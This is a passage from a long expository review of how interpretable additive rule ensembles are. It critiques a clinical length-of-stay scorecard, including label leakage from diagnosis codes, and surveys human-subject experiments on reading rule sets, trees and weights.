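where s is the rule's coverage as a share of the training cases. The square root is the standard deviation of an input that is 1 for a share s of the cases and 0 for the rest. The formula therefore measures how much the rule makes predictions differ between patients. A rule that adds 3 days for 10% of patients has an importance of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and a rule that adds 1 day for half of them has 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A rule that covers everyone has an importance of zero, however large its contribution, because it only shifts the constant.

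Ranking the rules by contribution alone changes their order. The rule about pressure support, at +3.05, moves from third place to first, and the rule about high plateau pressure moves from eighth to fourth. Liu and colleagues print both orders but not the share of patients each rule covers. A reader can therefore tell that the pressure-support rule's share is further from one half than the shares of the two rules that had ranked above it, but not whether the rule applies to one patient in five or one in fifty.

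For a single patient, Friedman and Popescu replace the square root with the difference between s and the rule's value, which is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. The rule that adds 3 days for 10% of patients then has an importance of 2.7 for a patient it covers and 0.3 for anyone else, so a rule counts even when it doesn't fire. A rule near the bottom of the general ranking can be the most important one for a particular patient.

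The formula scores each rule separately and ignores signs. If one rule added 3 days and another subtracted 3 days for the same 10% of patients, each would score 0.9, although they cancel out. The formula also gives no total for the ventilator. Friedman and Popescu have a separate score for inputs, which splits each rule's importance equally among the inputs in its conditions and adds up each input's shares. The ventilator would get a third of the importance of each of its four rules. That would probably place it high on the list, but the score wouldn't show that all four contributions disappear together.

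### When the diagnoses were known

Liu and colleagues write that the number of diagnoses and the patient's other illnesses are available at admission. This seems to be wrong, at least for the diagnoses. According to MIMIC's documentation, *diagnoses icd*, the hospital generates the diagnosis codes for billing at the end of the stay. A doctor using the scorecard after 24 hours would not yet have the number of diagnoses.

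The number of diagnoses may be partly a result of the stay. A patient who spends three weeks in intensive care has more time to develop infections and other complications, and each can add a diagnosis code. The +1.86 for at least 22 diagnoses could partly reflect this effect.

The mistake is common. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted something about the same hospital admission, 37 used diagnosis codes as inputs. To show how much these codes can reveal about the outcome, they trained models to predict death in hospital from the codes alone. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, partly because of codes such as brain death and palliative care. They did not study length of stay, so their result doesn't show how much the codes raised the R² values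 here.

Four of the ten rules use the number of diagnoses. The rules about metastatic cancer and cerebrovascular disease probably depend on the same diagnosis codes, since researchers usually derive such indicators from them. These two rules are less of a concern when the illness is chronic because, as Ramadan and colleagues point out, doctors often know about chronic conditions from earlier visits. Doctors could not know in advance about a stroke that happens during the stay.

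If doctors had recorded only 8 of the invented patient's 18 diagnoses after one day, the rules worth +2.93 and +3.05 would not apply. The prediction would fall from 8.16 to 2.18 days above average, even though the patient's condition would be the same.

The number of diagnosis codes in a patient's record also depends on who does the coding. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for people who build hospital prediction models, warns that coders can leave diagnoses out or record conditions that doctors considered but never confirmed. The threshold of 17 diagnoses might therefore select a different kind of patient in another hospital.

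All of this probably affects the boosted trees too, so the small gap between 0.31 and 0.32 may remain after a correction, but only a new experiment without the codes could confirm that. The short scorecard has an advantage here, because anyone who knows how hospitals assign codes can see the problem in it. The problem would be much harder to find in 8,000 paths. However, Liu and colleagues didn't notice it in the same ten rules.

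### From a rule to an explanation

Two other readings in the case study go beyond the rules or contradict them. In one, Liu and colleagues define a variable as cerebrovascular disease, which affects the blood vessels of the brain, but explain its rule in terms of "cardiac comorbidities", or heart disease. Although the rule has only one condition, the variable's abbreviated name, "cci_cvd", caused confusion.

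They also interpreted a high number of tidal-volume readings as a sign that the patient needed frequent ventilator adjustments. But they define the variable as the number of recorded measurements. A patient who came off the ventilator after three hours would have few of them, so the condition may simply identify patients who needed the ventilator for most of the day. The count could also reflect how closely staff monitored the patient.

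Reading the rules as causal is riskier still. Doctors use ventilators for people who can't breathe well enough on their own, and these people tend to stay longer because they are very ill. Taking a patient off the ventilator would not shorten the stay by 9.98 days, and might kill them. Similarly, the +3.05 for patients without pressure support is not a reason to switch them to it. Doctors often use that mode when a patient is getting ready to breathe alone, so its absence may only show that recovery is further off.

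A shorter predicted stay is not necessarily good news, so a doctor who took every negative contribution as a sign of recovery would misread the scorecard. One rule adds 1.65 days for ventilated patients who breathe fast and do not have metastatic cancer. Cancer can hardly speed recovery, but some patients with advanced cancer may die early or move to palliative care. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for the rule about high plateau pressure, which adds days only if bicarbonate is not extremely low. They think these patients are ill enough to need long ventilation but not so acidotic that they deteriorate rapidly.

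### No test with clinicians

Liu and colleagues, whose article appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in April 2026, use the case study to illustrate a statistical method. They write that the scorecard lets practitioners readily explain predictions, but the explanations of the rules are their own. They report no test of whether doctors or nurses could calculate a prediction correctly, notice that four rules depend on the ventilator, or make better decisions with the scorecard than without it.

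The case study also uses only one hospital, one random split of the data and one final set of rules. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for the R² values, so the difference of 0.01 could be larger or smaller in another sample. They don't report how many of the ten rules would reappear if they repeated the procedure. The upper age limit of 65 excludes many people who need intensive care.

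## Experiments with people who read rules

Liu and colleagues did not test their scorecard with clinicians. Behzadimanesh and colleagues likewise argue from the form of the rules, writing that people can easily work out threshold conditions in their heads and that the model combines them in a transparent way. Experiments are needed to test whether readers can do this, and experiments on rules measure several different things.

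Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible, but few people would accept it. Other experiments measure how quickly people answer, how easy they find a model, or which model they would choose to use.

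### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured how different kinds of complexity affect people who use a decision set, another name for an unordered rule set. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in the second half of 2018. More than half failed the practice questions and were excluded, leaving 367 in the analysis.

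The participants read about aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew about people. The rules matched symptoms to groups of drugs in a clinical version, and settings, such as weekends, to groups of food in a recipe version. Participants had to recommend a drug or food that fitted the rules, check whether a suggested one fitted, or decide whether the answer would change if one symptom or setting were different.

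One pair of experiments varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). Another pair varied the number of intermediate concepts, which are combinations of inputs that can recur in the rules. Some rule sets named each concept and defined it separately, while others wrote out the combination inside the rules. The last pair varied how often the case's inputs appeared in the rule set.

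The table gives the average change in response time, counting only correct answers. The last row comes from the experiments on size.

| Change | Clinical | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in the output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts spelled out instead of defined separately | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the inputs | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
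| Question about a changed input instead of a recommendation | +21.0 s | +13.7 s |

The effects of concepts were statistically significant in both versions, but the effect of repetition was not significant in either. The number of rules and output terms had a significant effect in only one version. This was the recipe version according to the article's text, but apparently the clinical version according to its table of results. Difficulty ratings mostly followed the response times.

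None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. Accuracy did depend on the type of question. In the experiments on size, the odds of correctly answering a question about a changed input were about a quarter or a fifth of the odds of getting a recommendation right. Someone who got 90% of the recommendations right would get roughly two thirds of the questions about changed inputs right.

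Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers may be working too hard to keep rules from repeating inputs. This advice may not apply to additive ensembles, because a repeated input can mean another contribution to add as well as another line to check, as in a decision set. The experiment did not include such sums.

### Sets, lists and layout

According to Lage and colleagues, people in a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues described parts of a model faster and more accurately when they read its rules as an unordered set than as an ordered list.

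*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a similar test with students. Each student saw one model from each of five learning methods and used each to predict two cases. The students were least accurate with the ordered list, and the article suggests that its "else-if" structure made it harder to follow. Yet they finished with the list faster than with two of the four unordered models, so a quick answer is weak evidence of understanding. The methods also produced models of different sizes, so the test can't separate the effect of order from that of size.

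*RuleMatrix* (2018) displayed an ordered list of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, as an interactive table. Nine people aged 22 to 30 completed 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average and got most answers right. They took longer when they had to search for and compare several rules. A reader of an additive ensemble has to do this for almost every prediction, since any rule might be active. One participant also had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold.

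Layout can change reading speed even when the rules stay the same. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment with 338 people from the US and the UK. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), separate groups watched a four-minute tutorial and then answered questions about rules in one of four formats. In the baseline format, conditions on the same input did not line up from one rule to the next. People answered fastest when the conditions were aligned and shown graphically instead of as text, and they were no less accurate or confident than people who saw the other formats.

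### Do shorter rules seem more plausible?

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied plausibility in five crowdsourced experiments with 390 people from the US, the UK and Canada, who gave 2,958 judgments. In the first experiment, participants compared pairs of learned rules that made the same prediction and covered similar numbers of cases, but usually differed in length. In one pair, one rule predicted that a mushroom was edible from its odour alone, and the other used four conditions on its gills, stalk, rings and spores. Participants said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it, but they didn't have to apply either rule.

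The table shows the correlation between rule length and plausibility, measured with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Topic | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after a test on AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
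| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |

The preference for longer rules was statistically significant for mushrooms and cities. No topic showed any sign of a preference for shorter rules.

Some participants may have preferred longer rules because they misunderstood AND. In everyday speech, someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites members of either group. In a rule, AND selects only members of both, so an extra condition can only reduce coverage. For the second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added screening questions in which one rule had conditions that excluded each other. The share of people who failed the screening rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

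Someone who makes this mistake with an additive ensemble would treat some inactive rules as active and wrongly add their contributions. The failure rates suggest that this basic error is common among people without training.

A well-known psychological experiment shows a related error. Participants read about Linda, a woman with a history of political activism, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In the original study, 85% chose the second option, although it can't be more likely than the first. The extra detail makes the statement seem more probable because it matches the description. An extra condition that sounds right could make a rule more convincing in the same way.

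In the third experiment, participants also saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They tended to prefer rules with higher success rates (τ = 0.24), but their preferences were not significantly related to the number of films covered (τ = −0.08). In one pair, a rule was right for 52% of 995 films and a longer rule for 53% of 55 films. The standard errors of these rates are about 1.6 and 6.7 percentage points, so the one-point difference is well within sampling error. Boosting can also produce rules that cover very few cases, and showing their coverage may not be enough to make readers cautious.

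One convincing condition can be enough to make a whole rule seem plausible. In the fourth experiment, other participants rated how relevant individual conditions or inputs seemed. On the cities data, a rule's plausibility correlated slightly more with the highest relevance rating among its conditions (0.31) than with their average rating (0.29). On the mushroom data, the correlation was 0.27 with the highest rating among a rule's inputs and −0.11 with their average. In the fifth experiment, a condition's familiarity, estimated from its prominence in Wikipedia's network of links, had no significant effect on plausibility.

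These experiments tested single rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose topics that participants could follow but not judge reliably. They note that they had no expert participants and no psychologist to advise on the design. Experience with a topic may change what people prefer. They cite a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students found larger models more understandable when the topic was familiar (employment) but smaller models more understandable when it was unfamiliar (contact lenses).

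The psychological explanations also need more evidence. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz described twenty biases that could affect readers of learned rules. They found no psychological studies of these biases that focused on machine learning.

### Rules compared with weights

An additive rule ensemble combines thresholds, as in a decision tree, with numbers to add, as in a linear model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested how well people understand each separately. A small neural network classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six inputs. Participants saw the network explained as a single decision tree ("rules"), a linear model ("weights"), or one of the two at random in each trial.

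The study included 340 people, after a comprehension test excluded another 300. Each participant first predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, with the explanation visible in some trials and hidden in others. They then tried to reverse its answer in 40 trials by changing one input. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the first task. The explanations agreed with the network in 90% of the cases, so someone who followed them perfectly would score about 90%.

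People predicted 78.7% of the answers correctly for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine when they could see the tree, but only 63.9% for both when they could not. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, which suggests that people remember weights more easily than a tree.

Neither the tree nor the weights worked better in every case. With the explanation visible, people were 78.7% accurate on mushrooms using the tree and 65.6% using weights. On wine, with the explanation hidden, people who had learned from weights were 72.3% accurate, compared with 63.9% for those who had learned from the tree. Rawshan and colleagues think the tree did better on mushrooms partly because it was slightly smaller there and partly because the effects of the inputs were less linear.

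Reversing an answer was much harder. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with the tree. Some failed even though they read the tree correctly, because it only approximated the network. They could move an input across a threshold in the tree without changing the network's answer. A rule ensemble that makes the predictions itself doesn't have this problem, so its readers would probably fail less often than these participants did.

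In an earlier stage of the study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud and found that some handled sums by ignoring small terms and estimating the rest. One student found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero, because the exact calculation was too complicated. Others judged from the direction of each weight without multiplying. These shortcuts could work well for an ensemble in which one rule dominates. They would be riskier for the crab model in the earlier audit, where up to 35 rules were active at once and small contributions could add up.

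The experiment also varied complexity, using a tree two or three levels deep and a linear model with three or six weights. Complexity had no significant effect on either task. But even the larger versions were small, and the comprehension test had already removed almost half of the recruits.

### Understanding a model and wanting to use it

In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) compared four ways of writing a model that predicts loan default or account fraud. They started with an equation that multiplies inputs raised to various powers. A "directional rule" keeps only the direction of each effect, for example that default is more likely when total payment is low. A scorecard gives points for meeting yes-or-no conditions, and a tally counts how many conditions hold.

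Thirty-six people read all four forms for both tasks. For every form, 92% to 100% of the answers correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction. But people found the three simpler forms easier to understand than the equation, and the form they chose for practical use depended on their profession. The table compares the choices of 14 people who worked in finance or risk with those of 20 AI researchers. It also gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases. Random guessing would score about 0.10 for loans and 0.09 for fraud.

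| Form | Chosen by finance professionals | Chosen by AI researchers | Score, loans | Score, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 14% | 10% | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% | 0.329 or 0.300 | 0.333 or 0.291 |

The AI researchers preferred the least accurate forms, but Lumadjeng and colleagues hadn't told them how accurate the forms were. Some might have chosen differently if they had known. The groups were also small, and the study recorded stated preferences instead of actual decisions.

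The comprehension scores are high partly because the question was easy. It requires only the direction of one effect, which even the equation shows in the sign of an exponent. Working out a decision also requires knowing how the model combines its conditions. The loan scorecard gives 5 points each for high interest received and low total payment, 2 each for a long time since the last payment and a small last payment, and 1 for each of three other conditions. It flags applicants with at least 11 points. The tally flags anyone who meets at least six of the seven conditions. An applicant who meets only the first three gets 12 points, so the scorecard flags them, but the tally doesn't. A participant could know that all three conditions raise the risk without knowing what either model would decide.

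The scorecard and the tally are the closest of these models to a boosted rule ensemble, because several conditions can hold at once and the reader adds up their points. But each condition uses a different input, and neither model has joint conditions or rules that correct earlier ones. Lumadjeng and colleagues derived both from a single equation, without boosting.

People may also prefer a model because they agree with it. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, asked 14 students to write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. The students received more accurate rules as a guide, but most preferred to write rules that matched their own reasoning. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." The students were less sure about numbers and often asked for help choosing thresholds.

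In a larger study of 43 people, those who could edit a decision tree understood the AI better than those who could only read the tree. Editing a boosted ensemble would be harder, because its rules' contributions depend on each other. If a reader deletes the rule for houses with at least 8 rooms from the six-house model and changes nothing else, the total squared error is 9, compared with 6 if the program refits the remaining rule.

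### The missing test of boosted ensembles

No published experiment seems to have tested how well people understand an additive ensemble of overlapping rules learned by boosting. The table shows what participants read in the main studies.

| Study | Model | Contributions to add? |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Value Rule Sets* | four unordered models and an ordered list | no |
| *RuleMatrix* | ordered list | no |
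| Lage and colleagues | hand-written unordered sets | no |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | pairs of single rules | no |
| *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* | rule sets | no |
| Rawshan and colleagues | one decision tree or one linear model | only for the linear model |
| Lumadjeng and colleagues | equation, directional rule, scorecard, tally | for the scorecard and tally |
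| Chen and colleagues | one decision tree | no |

*VisRuler* (2021) comes closest in its source of rules. It describes a visual tool for working with rules from boosted trees and from bagged trees, which are trained independently on random samples. For the first question in the user study, all participants decided to leave out an input called "Generosity", taking two minutes on average. The slowest question took about six minutes, and the answers to it were very accurate. The study tested whether the tool helps people make decisions, so good answers may be due to its charts and filters as much as to the rules.

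In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) tested explanations that have basic weights for typical cases and increments for unusual ones, so users can reuse what they have already learned. The increments resemble boosted rules, which also add corrections for parts of the data. However, users in the study multiplied weights by input values and didn't have to work out which of many overlapping rules applied.

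The existing studies support the claim about local patterns most strongly for reading a single rule. People can usually tell what one condition does, although many misunderstand AND. There is less evidence on tracing a prediction through several active rules, and almost none on understanding a whole ensemble. For example, no participant had to notice that four lines of the intensive-care scorecard depend on the same ventilator, or that a negative contribution in the car-price model only corrects another rule.

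### Do size counts predict understanding?

Size seems to predict reading time to some extent. Lage and colleagues found that each additional rule added about a second. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues in which larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, though the link was weaker in parts of the study. They also cite a 2016 study by Piltaver and colleagues that found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how well people understood them. But Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of size on accuracy, and Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference at all between their smaller and larger explanations.

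These results are more compatible than they seem. The decision sets had at most ten rules, and the largest trees in Rawshan and colleagues' study had at most eight end points. Within that range, careful readers can make up for extra length by taking more time. The experiments can't show whether this holds for 50 rules, or for the 500 to 1,000 that accurate boosted ensembles often contain.

Several things that the counts leave out had larger effects than a few additional rules. One more intermediate concept slowed readers as much as five or six more rules. A question about a changed input slowed them as much as 14 to 18 more rules would, which is more than the whole range that Lage and colleagues tested. Layout changed reading speed even when the size stayed the same. In Lumadjeng and colleagues' study, all four forms of a model used the same inputs and so had the same input count, but people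 found the equation harder to understand than the other three.

Small differences in benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of how well people understand a model. On the Iris data, ordinary boosting had a median complexity of 8 at the easiest target and oblique boosting had 9, a difference too small to conclude that the first model is easier to understand. A reduction from thousands of rules to ten is stronger evidence, because nobody could read the larger model in full.

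The weights these counts give to rules, conditions and variables are also untested. Behzadimanesh and colleagues count each as one unit. In their experiments on size, Lage and colleagues varied the number of rules and the length of their outputs, but not the number of conditions per rule. They focused on outputs because readers could quickly scan conditions for the relevant terms but had to work through the whole output. Their results therefore can't show whether one rule with four conditions is easier to use than two rules with two conditions each.

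The most relevant finding for oblique conditions is that readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out an intermediate concept than when they had to look up its definition. This result, which surprised Lage and colleagues, might be a reason to write out a weighted sum instead of naming it, but the concepts in the experiment were new to the participants and involved no arithmetic. A doctor who already knows the body-mass index would not need to look it up, and Lage and colleagues propose testing whether familiarity changes the result.
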